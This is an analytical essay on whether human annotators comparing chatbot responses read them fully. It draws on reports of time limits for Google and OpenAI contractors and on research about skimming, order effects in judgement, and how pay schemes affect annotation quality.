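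We also can't tell from the story timings whether people spend proportionally longer on longer responses, because nearly all the stories were about the same length. If annotators spent the same 5.2 minutes on every pair, an average reader would get through about 1,240 words of a pair with 2,000-word responses, or 31 per cent. If they spent four times as long on four times the text, the share of the text they could read would stay the same. PreferRead's annotators got through about 178 to 190 words a minute, but their responses were all short, so this pace is weak evidence of how they would handle one of 2,000 words.

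### The limits that employers set

Many paid annotators can't work at their own pace, as the undergraduates could. For the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that evaluates responses for Google. One had 30 minutes for each task when she began. About six months later, the limit fell to 15 minutes, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and sometimes more.

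Fifteen minutes is enough to read two such responses, so the cut from 30 minutes mainly reduced the time for checking and rating. If she was comparing pairs, as another GlobalLogic worker described doing, reading both responses once would take about 4.2 minutes. That would leave 25.8 minutes for checking and rating under the old limit and 10.8 under the new one, a fall of 58 per cent. If checking a claim takes two minutes, she could have checked 12 claims before the change and five after it. She told Bansal that the tighter limit made her doubt the quality of her work, which is consistent with these estimates.

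The same 15-minute limit could prevent workers from fully reading longer responses. To read two 2,000-word responses in that time, a worker would have to read 267 words a minute, which is faster than average, and would have no time left to check the responses or choose between them. Another worker, Rachael Sawyer, described having to finish dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each. Reading the same pair in ten minutes would require 400 words a minute. However, much of Sawyer's work was moderating violent and sexual content, and Bansal does not say how long those texts were.

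An employer can also hurry people without a timer. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but then asked why she had spent an hour on a task. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Bansal also cites a TechCrunch report that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors on its Gemini chatbot skip prompts outside their expertise. Google told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

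The shortest known time limit comes from older instructions for people who assessed Bard, Google's previous chatbot. Alba (2023), in Bloomberg's *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that the instructions gave some of them as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Alba does not give the length of the answers, so the deadline is hard to judge. Three minutes is ample for reading 150 words, but too short for most people to read two 500-word responses, which would take 333 words a minute with no time for anything else.

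At the other end of the range, Nieman Lab describes a journalist who rates chatbot responses on Outlier, an annotation platform, mostly in 30-minute blocks. She reviews real chat histories, so she may have to read a whole conversation as well as the latest response. The table below gives the most an average reader could read within each of these time limits.

| Time limit | Reported by | Most words an average reader could read | Most words per response in a pair |
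|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Alba | 714 | 357 |
| 10 minutes | Bansal | 2,380 | 1,190 |
| 15 minutes | Bansal | 3,570 | 1,785 |
| 30 minutes | Bansal, Nieman Lab | 7,140 | 3,570 |

All these maximums assume that the annotator only reads the responses. How much less annotators can read in practice depends on their instructions. Under the Bard guidelines, annotators had to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", but did not need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. In one worked example, a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film counted as a minor flaw. A short deadline is more reasonable for a quick judgement than for a full check. But annotators must still read the whole answer to judge all of it, even quickly, and they were assessing subjects as serious as medication doses.

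These accounts come from a small number of people, most of them unhappy with their jobs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union group AWU-CWA and the campaign organisation TechEquity, gives somewhat broader evidence from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Some employers give workers an average estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers who had such estimates felt they were often too short to do the task accurately.

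That finding covers many kinds of data work, not only comparing responses. It is also based on what workers felt, and a worker can have time to read a response but not enough to check it. The unions and campaigners behind the survey want better conditions for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Still, the result agrees with the press reports and makes it less likely that they describe only a few unusual projects.

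Being too slow can cost a worker the task. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, a personal blog post about a temporary AI-training job, recalls tools that timed out and passed the work to someone else if he exceeded the expected time. His employer also calculated performance measures from how long he took. Salomons considered himself a quick worker but found that he had to rush. His tasks included reviewing chatbot output as well as matching images and writing prompts, so it isn't clear which of them had the tightest limits. (Payment per item gives people a separate reason to hurry.)

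Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the Google contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google denied this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its employees' performance. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions.

Google also said in 2023 and 2025 that the ratings don't directly affect its models. In 2025, it told the Guardian that they were one of many combined data points that help to measure how well its systems work. On the plainest reading, Google uses the ratings to test its models and not to train them, though the word "directly" leaves some room for other uses, such as fitting a reward model or choosing which version of a chatbot to release. So the reports about Google are good evidence that people who compare responses for a leading developer have worked under tight time limits, but they don't establish that rushed labels went into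 a reward model. Even if Google uses the ratings only for testing, hurried reading could still make the worse version of a model look better.

### What a recorded time can prove

A recorded time puts an upper limit on how much of the text a person could have read:

largest possible share read = reading speed × time ÷ number of words

The fastest annotator in the story study took 1.8 minutes per pair, and the average pair had 1,068 words. At 320 words a minute, the top of the usual range for fiction, the annotator could have read at most 54 per cent of the average pair. At Tinker's "very fast" 500 words a minute, the maximum is 84 per cent. The researchers did not measure reading speed separately, so a full reading is very unlikely but not strictly ruled out.

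Very short times are more conclusive. Rayner and colleagues put the limit at 1,000 words a minute, so anyone who judges two 2,000-word responses in less than four minutes has not read both properly. Between four and eight minutes, a full reading would still take more than 500 words a minute. A developer that logs when a pair appears and when the annotator clicks could identify such cases without an eye tracker. It would also need to know whether the annotator had seen either response before, since people read familiar text faster.

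A person who spends too little time to read both responses in full may have skimmed both, read one carefully and ignored the other, or asked a chatbot to choose. The time alone doesn't show which. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors treat very fast completion as one sign of AI use. A label made quickly can still be right, since some pairs have an obvious winner.

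A long time shows only that a full reading was possible. The annotator may have spent most of it checking one fact, hesitating over a close choice or doing something else. Several annotators in the story study had pairs open for more than ten minutes, and the researchers capped those times in their plots. Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted paying no attention to the responses, then choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Such a person could leave a pair open for five minutes before clicking. Annotators who skim or use a chatbot have a reason to wait like this where reviewers treat speed as suspicious.

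## Why do readers stop early, and does the opening count for more?

Even annotators with plenty of time may not finish a response, because people tend to stop looking for information once they feel sure of their answer. This matters little if the response is equally good throughout, but they will miss a flaw that appears only at the end. Annotators who do finish may also give the ending less weight than the opening. In one experiment with real exam markers in Georgia, errors in the first half of an essay lowered the score more than the same errors in the second half, although nobody recorded how far the markers had read.

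### Stopping when the answer seems good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for taking the first option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one. In 1991 Jon Krosnick, who studies surveys, applied the idea to people who answer questionnaires. A careful answer takes several steps: working out what the question means, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgement and fitting it to the options on offer. Krosnick argued that people do these steps carelessly, or skip some, when the question is hard or when they lack the ability or motivation to answer it well. Comparing two long responses is hard, and an annotator's fortieth pair of the day is probably less interesting than the first. (Pay may affect motivation too.)

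People also need less information than they expect. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, tested this with 207 people and 40 paintings in the same style. One group looked at the paintings one at a time and reported when they knew whether they liked the style, which took 3.5 paintings on average. The other group predicted that they would need 16.3, even though they had already seen small copies of all 40. People had to look at every painting no matter when they decided, so impatience doesn't easily explain the early verdicts. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) replicated the result.

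Another of Klein and O'Brien's experiments is closer to annotation. They asked 124 business students to write short essays about their management experience for an imaginary job, exactly as many as a hiring manager would want to read. The students wrote 3.81 essays on average. Professional hiring managers then read the essays one by one and stopped after 2.09. However, Klein and O'Brien had told the managers to stop as soon as they had a general sense of the applicant, whereas annotators are often told to read everything. The experiment also doesn't show whether the unread essays would have changed anyone's mind.

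Often they wouldn't have. *Digital Identity*, a study of home-sharing websites, found that people who picked three pieces of information about a host gave much the same ratings as people who saw all seven, as *Digital Identity* reports in the lead-up to its second experiment. Klein and O'Brien also had people guess the winners of 20 elections from photographs of the candidates. Those who saw each pair for one second did as well as those who saw it for five, with about 15 right answers, yet 60 per cent of the people who could buy extra viewing time did so. (The researchers had picked elections in which the more competent-looking candidate usually won.)

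People who stop too early may not notice that anything is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants all the facts about an invented situation and gave others about half. *The illusion of information adequacy* argues that people seldom ask what they haven't been told, and so assume they know enough. An annotator who has read only the five good steps in the kettle response has no reason to suspect that a tip about bleach follows. Asking annotators whether they read enough to decide is therefore a poor check on whether they did.

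### How skimmers spend their time

Readers can leave one paragraph early and start the next without abandoning the whole text. Reader and Payne (2007) gave people four online texts about the human heart, each about 1,500 words long, and either 7 or 15 minutes to study them. Even those with 15 minutes would have had to read 400 words a minute to finish all four. Far more people used a form of satisficing, staying with a text as long as it seemed good enough, than followed the sensible plan of glancing at all four and then choosing the most suitable. When Reader and Payne added an outline of each text, sampling the texts first became the most common strategy, but people learned no more than before.

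Duggan and Payne (2009) suggest in *Text Skimming* that people skimming a single document keep track of how quickly they are learning something useful and skip to the next section, probably the next paragraph, when the rate falls too low. In their first experiment, 32 students each read two articles of a little over 3,000 words, adapted from *Scientific American* and divided into 11 pages. They had just over five minutes for each, so finishing would have meant reading 600 words a minute. They could skim one article as they liked, but saw only the first or second half of the other and read it at their normal speed.

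Afterwards the students judged whether 54 statements were consistent with the article. Skimmers did better on the important points than people who had read half the text, but no better on minor details or inferences. They were also more likely to judge a statement consistent, whether or not it was. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they have understood more than they have.

The second experiment casts doubt on the idea that skimmers can pick out the important parts. Its comparison group saw half of every paragraph, with rows of Xs over the rest, and skimmers did not do significantly better than this group on any type of statement. Skimming may therefore help mostly because it spreads attention across the whole text. Earlier experiments that Duggan and Payne review also found little evidence of readers selecting the important information, since when people read faster, they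 generally lost important and unimportant information at about the same rate.

The second experiment also tracked the skimmers' eyes. They spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of a page, and more on the early pages of the article. Only the first of these findings is strong evidence that they were satisficing. The drop across pages also appeared in most of the groups that had only half the text and were told to read at normal speed, so some of it probably comes from running out of time. Favoring the first half of each paragraph didn't clearly help skimmers remember more, because people who saw only first halves remembered no more than people who saw only second halves.

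A skimmer of this kind might still catch the bleach tip. In the first experiment, students visited 9.2 of the 11 pages on average, and nearly all went through them in order. Someone who reads the start of every paragraph in the kettle response will see the tip if it comes early enough in the last paragraph. But these students expected a test on the whole article, whereas annotators can stop reading once they have reached a verdict.

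López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire (2012) studied a task with this feature. Their 22 participants had to decide quickly whether a paragraph was more closely related to a given topic than one they had read before. The researchers tried to predict when each person would stop reading, using the number of times the reader's eyes had already paused on the paragraph and how much the two paragraphs differed in their closeness to the topic. In this model, a reader could therefore stop because of the comparison, even if the current paragraph is still informative. Judging relevance is much simpler than judging quality, though, and the texts were only a paragraph long.

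### When is early stopping a mistake?

A simple calculation shows when stopping early is sensible. Suppose an annotator compares two ten-paragraph responses by reading the first paragraph of each, then the second, and so on. Each comparison favours the better response 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The annotator starts with no preference and stops once they are 90 per cent confident that one response is better.

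The evidence is easiest to add up as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that Response 1 is better to the probability that Response 2 is. No preference is log-odds of 0, and 90 per cent confidence is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Each comparison that favours Response 1 adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and each one that favours Response 2 subtracts the same amount. After two comparisons in favour of Response 1, the total is 1.69, or 84 per cent confidence. A third brings it to 2.54, or 93 per cent, and the annotator stops with seven paragraphs of each response unread.

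If the comparisons disagree, the annotator continues until one response leads by three or the text ends. The table compares this annotator with one who reads all ten paragraphs and chooses the response that won more comparisons. Both choose at random if the responses are tied at the end. In the last two rows, one response has a flaw in its final paragraph that is serious enough to decide the choice, and any annotator who reaches it recognises it.

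| | Stops at 90 per cent confidence | Reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of paragraphs read in each response | 5.7 | 10 |
| Correct choices when quality is even throughout | 89 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Correct choices when the flaw is equally likely to be in either response | 58 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Correct choices when the flawed response has the better opening | 22 per cent | 100 per cent |

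When quality is even throughout each response, the early stopper skips over 40 per cent of the reading and loses one percentage point of accuracy. An employer might prefer this annotator, who could judge more pairs in the same time. But the early stopper decides before the tenth paragraph 84 per cent of the time, and so misses any flaw there. The last row describes pairs like the kettle example, where the earlier paragraphs of the flawed response win 70 per cent of the comparisons. If one pair in ten had an ending that reversed the verdict, and the flaw were equally likely to be in either response, the early stopper would be right 86 per cent of the time and the full reader 91 per cent.

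Demanding more confidence only partly prevents early stopping. An annotator who wants to be 99 per cent sure needs a lead of six comparisons, and will still stop before the last paragraph 27 per cent of the time. The confidence figure is only right if the unread paragraphs resemble the ones before them, and an annotator can't check this by reading more good paragraphs at the start.

Real paragraphs aren't independent. If a response begins clearly, it will probably continue clearly, so the second and third comparisons partly repeat the first and should add less than 0.85 each. An annotator who ignores this will be overconfident, but will also lose less by skipping the rest. So the cost of early stopping depends mostly on how often endings contain something that the openings don't predict. (What happens to the labels in such cases is a separate question.)

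### Does late information count for less?

An annotator could also read the bleach tip but give it too little weight because five good steps came first. This would be a primacy effect. In a recency effect, the latest information has the most influence.

Solomon Asch gave the best-known demonstration of primacy in 1946. He described an imaginary person to two groups using the same six adjectives, ordered from "intelligent" to "envious" for one group and in reverse for the other. The group that heard the good traits first formed a better impression. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes a similar result from 1970, with lists that began with words like "self-disciplined" and ended with words like "moody".

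Asch thought the first words changed how people understood the later ones. For example, "critical" may sound like a virtue in someone already known to be intelligent. But this can't explain every primacy effect, because a number means the same thing wherever it appears, and in *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people who saw a series of numbers and then guessed the average still gave more weight to the early ones.

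Other experiments found recency, or no effect of order at all. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain when each occurs with their belief-adjustment model, which they set out most fully in 1992. In it, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the belief after the k-th piece of evidence, s(x_k) is how strongly that piece seems to count for or against, R is the point of comparison, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people judge whether evidence supports a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight is proportional to the current belief, S_(k−1), for negative evidence and to 1 − S_(k−1) for positive evidence. A strong belief therefore falls more after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence than a weak one does (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence,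 Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

In the kettle case, suppose the belief that Response 1 is good, S, starts at 0.5. Suppose also that the vinegar steps count for +0.5 and the bleach tip for −0.5, with negative evidence weighted by exactly S and positive evidence by exactly 1 − S. If the steps come first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls by 0.75 × 0.5 to about 0.38. If the bleach tip comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises by 0.75 × 0.5 to about 0.63. The final belief is lower when the bleach tip comes last, which is a recency effect. Two positive pieces of evidence would lead to the same final belief in either order.

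These formulas assume that people update their belief as they go. If they wait until the end, the model lets the first item serve as the starting point, and the later items together adjust it too little. That produces primacy. For mixed evidence, the predictions are as follows:

| Evidence | Judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Few items, each simple | Recency | Primacy |
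| Few items, each complex | Recency | Recency |
| Many items | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

When items are complex, later ones count for more (recency), even if people give only one judgement at the end, because they have to process the items one at a time and update their belief as they go. In a long series, earlier items tend to count for more (primacy), because people tire or because each new item adds little to what they already know.

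The model predicts recency for an annotator who reads everything with care, even though recording one choice at the end might suggest primacy. This is because paragraphs are complex items and a response usually has only a few of them. On this account, an annotator who reaches the bleach tip will probably take it seriously, and the main danger is that they stop reading before it. For very long responses, the prediction shifts towards primacy.

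Experiments with financial evidence support the recency half of the model. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) found the effect among professional auditors, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that it grew as the pieces of evidence conflicted more. It persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that recency is typical when people judge soon after the last item and that primacy tends to replace it after a long enough delay. Annotators usually choose as soon as they finish reading, although by then some time may have passed since they read the end of the first response.

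### Errors early and late in essays

Studies of essay marking are closer to annotation than studies that use lists of adjectives, because markers read connected prose and judge its quality. In *Effects of Introductions and Conclusions in Assessment of Student Essays* (Townsend et al., 1993), undergraduates graded essays with the same main body but better or worse introductions or conclusions. The introduction affected the grade more than the conclusion did. This difference may not be due to position alone, since an introduction tells readers what to expect and a conclusion often repeats what they already know. A bad introduction would probably do more damage even if readers weighed every part equally.

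Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, solved this problem by moving the same kinds of errors from one half of an essay to the other. He made two versions of each of 20 essays from a writing exam for students in Georgia's public universities. One version had 16 errors in the first half and 3 in the second, and the other had the reverse. Helpers copied them out by hand on official exam paper, and the testing office mixed them into a real marking session in 1998. Three markers who didn't know about the experiment scored each version from 1 to 4.

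The average score was 1.87 when most of the errors came early and 2.15 when they came late. Markers gave a 3 or a 4 in 5 of 60 cases with early errors and in 17 of 60 with late errors. However, 4 of 20 essays failed in each group, so the position of the errors affected how good an essay seemed but not how many passed. For preference labels, the scores matter more than the pass rate. A difference of 0.28 points could decide between two responses of similar quality, though it won't make up for a terrible one.

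Gardiner concludes that first impressions influenced the markers and were hard to change. But he would have seen the same result if some markers had stopped reading halfway, since they would have missed most of the late errors. Markers in such sessions work quickly, and he had no record of how much they read.

Gardiner's second experiment makes stopping early less likely. Twelve experienced markers read five-paragraph essays on a computer, which showed the next paragraph only after they had scored the essay so far. Ten points on their scale equalled one point on the exam's scale. Gardiner varied the position of the errors, the sophistication of the introduction and the organisation of the essay, which gave six pairs of conditions that differed only in where the errors were. Across the six pairs, essays with late errors had final scores 1.4 points higher on average. This is 0.14 points on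 the exam's scale, half the gap in the first experiment.

The second experiment is too noisy to attribute the other half to text that markers in the first experiment never read. The late-error essays were significantly ahead in only two of the six pairs and slightly behind in two others. Gardiner also used different essays for each condition, so their original quality could affect the comparison. In three conditions with the same type of first paragraph, the average score after that paragraph ranged from 18.4 to 24.1, a larger gap than any of the final differences between early and late errors.

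Still, the results don't fit the belief-adjustment model well. Under the model, markers who score an essay after every paragraph should show recency, but there was little sign of it. When the number of errors rose halfway through, the running score fell significantly in only one of the six conditions. Averaging may partly explain this, because a bad fourth paragraph is only a quarter of what the marker has read so far. But averaging alone would give the early-error and late-error essays the same final score, and on average their final scores differed.

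In the third experiment, the same 12 markers judged portfolios of three essays, one of which could be much better or worse than the others. It made no significant difference whether that essay came first, second or last. The markers were instructed to suspend judgement until they had finished, which may have helped prevent an effect of order, but Gardiner didn't test a group without that instruction. The breaks between essays may also have made each one easier to weigh separately. With only 12 markers and six portfolios of this kind, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

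None of these experiments used preference annotators. A direct test could put the bleach tip near the start of Response 1 for half the annotators and at the end for the other half, and track their reading. Suppose annotators chose Response 1 more often when the tip came late. If that difference disappeared among those who had read the tip, it would suggest that the others had stopped before reaching it. A difference that remained would suggest that annotators give less weight to what comes late. People who read to the end may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect, but it would separate two explanations that Gardiner's main experiment can't tell apart.

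### The first response and the first paragraph

Giving more weight to a response's opening is different from preferring whichever response appears first. *First Is Best* (2012) tested the second effect with pairs of names, such as Jim and Jon. On a measure of automatic preference, people associated the first name more strongly with the word "better", but order made no difference to the preferences they reported. Annotators' choices are also self-reports, and annotators in PreferRead favoured neither the first nor the second response.

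Developers can deal with a preference for the first response by showing the pair to half the annotators in one order and to the rest in reverse. Swapping the order doesn't address primacy within a response. If the two kettle responses change places, the bleach tip moves to the other side of the screen but is still in the last paragraph.

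## Does paying by the piece make annotators read less?

A piece rate gives annotators a reason to stop reading, because each extra minute on one pair delays the payment for the next. In the most direct comparison, people searched graphs for signs of distant planets. Those paid per graph spent 38 per cent less time on each than those paid by the minute, and they missed more. But people on a fixed payment don't always rush. English teachers paid a set sum to rate 400 short stories took over a minute on each, long enough to read it.

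### What two more minutes of reading are worth

Suppose an annotator already has a favourite and is deciding whether to read the rest of both responses. Reading on takes t minutes, and each minute costs c, the money they could have earned by starting the next pair. For someone who cares only about money, it pays only if

audit rate × gain in the chance of passing × loss on failing > c × t

The audit rate is the share of labels the employer checks. The loss includes any future work the annotator loses by failing a check.

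If the employer audits 5 per cent of labels, reading on raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and failing costs $20, reading on is worth $0.10 to the annotator (0.05 × 0.10 × $20). The two minutes it takes cost $0.50 at $15 an hour, so the annotator stops. To make reading on worthwhile, the employer could audit over 25 per cent of labels or make failure cost more than $100. It could also audit pairs whose correct label depends on the ending, since reading on would then raise the chance of passing by much more than 10 points.

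An annotator paid by the hour loses no earnings by reading on, because they get $0.50 for the two minutes whichever pair they spend them on. The only drawbacks are effort and boredom. If they would pay less than five cents to avoid a minute of reading, reading on is worthwhile even with this weak audit.

A timer or quota can make reading further cost the annotator money again. Suppose the employer expects 12 pairs an hour, or one every five minutes, and each missing pair costs the annotator $1.25 on average through lost shifts or dismissal. Two more minutes of reading is two-fifths of the time for a pair, so it again costs the annotator $0.50.

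Employers can check labels cheaply by comparing them with other annotators' labels, but this fails if the others skim too. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators choose the kettle response because they never reach the bleach tip in its last paragraph. Someone who also stops early will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for someone who reads the tip and chooses the other response. Reading to the end therefore lowers an annotator's chance of passing the check by 60 percentage points, and more frequent checks increase the penalty.

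### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, showed how fast some people work when paid by the piece. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.20 to read a story of up to 150 words and rate its grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each of 200 stories. The stories were written by people in some experiments and by GPT-2, an early language model, in others.

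Mechanical Turk's records overstated the time spent, because some workers opened several tasks at once and did them one after another. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker averaged 360 seconds a story in Mechanical Turk's records but only 22 seconds by this measure, with a median of 13. At $0.20 a story, a worker who spends 13 seconds on each earns about $55 an hour, compared with about $10 at 70 seconds each.

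The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds. This discarded 42 per cent of the ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 per cent in individual experiments. (The paper's introduction calls the 42 per cent a share of workers, but its account of the filtering makes clear that it is a share of ratings. A few very active workers did much of the rating, so the two could differ a lot.)

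Some workers below the threshold may have read every story. At the average reading speed for fiction, 150 words take about 35 seconds, so a worker with a median of 39 seconds could have read each story and rated it quickly, but a worker with a median of 13 seconds almost certainly did not read every story.

The table gives the average ratings of the human-written stories in one of the experiments before and after filtering, alongside the average ratings from three English teachers.

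| | All workers | Without the fast workers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| Coherence | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| Likability | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

Filtering closed most of the gap in coherence but less than a third of the gap in grammar. Coherence depends on how sentences fit together, so it makes sense that hasty readers would judge it least accurately, though this is only one experiment.

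The teachers averaged 70 seconds on each human-written story and 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story. The Mechanical Turk workers averaged longer, at 135 and 92 seconds. Workers who accept a batch of tasks, take a break and then submit them all in quick succession raise the average without reading more, so the average can be high even when many workers skim.

Each teacher received $125 for 400 stories, so they too could raise their hourly earnings by rushing. The researchers knew these teachers personally, which may have made the teachers more careful, but three others hired through the freelance website Upwork, for $175 each, gave similar results. Who the annotators are and how they expect to be judged may matter as much as how they are paid.

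Employers on Mechanical Turk often screen workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that employers accepted. This did little to keep out fast workers. When Karpinska and colleagues required a rate of 99 per cent and 10,000 approved tasks, the time filter still removed 35 per cent of the data. Employers seldom reject work, and an estimated 95 per cent of workers have approval rates of 98 per cent or more.

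Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories rated them about as highly as other workers rated the human ones, but workers who saw both side by side clearly preferred the human stories, giving them an average relevance score of 3.49 versus 2.70. This result is more encouraging for preference labels, because preference annotators also see two texts together. However, GPT-2 often wandered off the prompt early in a story, and a skimmer could notice that.

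### More recent crowd studies

The 42 per cent figure describes one platform in about 2021 and shouldn't be taken as the rate of skimming today. Results since then vary. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. The students were also more accurate (81 per cent against 69), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

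In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 workers from the platform CloudResearch Connect labelled texts from published studies. Each worker labelled only 20 texts, to limit fatigue. The workers agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did.

PreferRead's annotators did better, although they also earned a fixed amount for a fixed number of pairs. Very few of their trials had to be dropped for low coverage. But they knew the software was tracking their cursor, which gave them a strong reason to keep reading. None of these three studies varied the form of payment, so they can't show how much of the poor work comes from piece rates.

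### Does different pay produce better work?

Paying more per task seems to increase the amount of work people do more reliably than its quality. According to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, Mason and Watts found in 2009 that workers on a higher piece rate completed more tasks but did them no better. One possible reason, from the audit calculation, is that doubling the piece rate may double what a worker loses when a task fails, but it also doubles what they could earn by moving on to the next one.

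Mao and colleagues instead varied how they paid workers, while trying to keep hourly earnings similar. Their 356 Mechanical Turk workers looked for small dips in graphs of a star's brightness, which can mean a planet is passing in front of the star. The researchers had added artificial dips, so they knew the right answers.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Graphs per worker | Dips found | Marks that were correct | Earnings per hour |
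|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.033 per graph | 21 | 61 | 45 per cent | 66 per cent | $5.58 |
| $0.08 per minute | 35 | 46 | 50 per cent | 71 per cent | $4.80 |
| $0.02 per mark | 28 | 39 | 49 per cent | 64 per cent | $4.80 |

Workers paid by the minute did fewer graphs than workers paid by the graph, but did them better. The improvement was modest for 62 per cent more time, and they were inactive for 15 per cent of their time, compared with 10 per cent for those paid by the graph. Workers also responded closely to what earned them money, as those paid for each mark made more marks and were wrong more often.

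*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) used a task closer to reading a long response. The researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus.

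Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally improved by the same amount. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts, but each worker could proofread only one article, so the extra money didn't make it more profitable to hurry on to the next. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that workers fear rejection and try harder when there is more to lose. When they told workers without a bonus that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment, those workers found 1.5 fewer. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

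U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment. An annotator may therefore read carefully if they wrongly believe the employer checks every label, or less carefully if they have never heard of anyone failing a check.

A second experiment suggests that a weak incentive doesn't always make people stop reading early. Workers who needed to find only five mistakes for the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed to find 25 per cent of the mistakes others found, although the two targets were nearly the same. But the line numbers of the mistakes showed that the first group hadn't stopped reading any sooner. They may have read less attentively throughout. Preference annotators have more reason to stop early, because they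 may feel they have already made their choice, while a proofreader can find a mistake on any line.

A five-cent bonus had little effect, but each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Bonuses made no clear difference on other tasks, such as transcribing heavily accented speech, where people who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only where more effort produces better work. In preference annotation, that depends on the pair. Extra reading could reverse the choice in the kettle example, but it adds nothing when one response is plainly bad from its first line.

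Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that workers did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. The two best schemes added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08, according to the summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One of these schemes penalised workers for disagreeing with others. Such schemes help when most workers are right, but with the kettle pair they would reward annotators for predicting what skimmers choose.

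### What workers say about pay and rejection

Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) and kept about 150 responses. On average, the workers wanted at least $13.72 an hour to accept a task. 73 per cent said bonuses would make them try harder, and 49 per cent said the same of higher basic pay, but some doubted that employers would pay the bonus. One worker warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them.

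The workers worried about their approval rates because many employers accept only people with very high ones. A rejection can therefore cost a worker far more than the $0.20 paid for the task. Some of Mao and colleagues' workers stopped early because they were unsure their work was good enough. They feared rejection, but some also said they didn't want to give the researchers bad data, a motive the audit calculation leaves out.

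Minimum response times seem to be a poor way to prevent rushing. Huang and colleagues' respondents said they often just wait, or do something else, until the minimum has passed.

### Gold questions and bonuses

A gold question is a task with a known answer that an employer hides among ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested them on 90 annotators from Prolific in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). Each annotator judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold. Anyone who got both gold pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

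For 45 annotators, the two gold pairs looked like all the others. Those who passed them were right on 92.2 per cent of the seven ordinary pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1 per cent. For the other 45, the same gold pairs included an instruction to select a particular response, and the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. The hidden gold pairs therefore separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, although with groups this small the difference could be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that it made anybody more careful. Two gold pairs are also a weak test, since a person clicking at random would pass both a quarter of the time.

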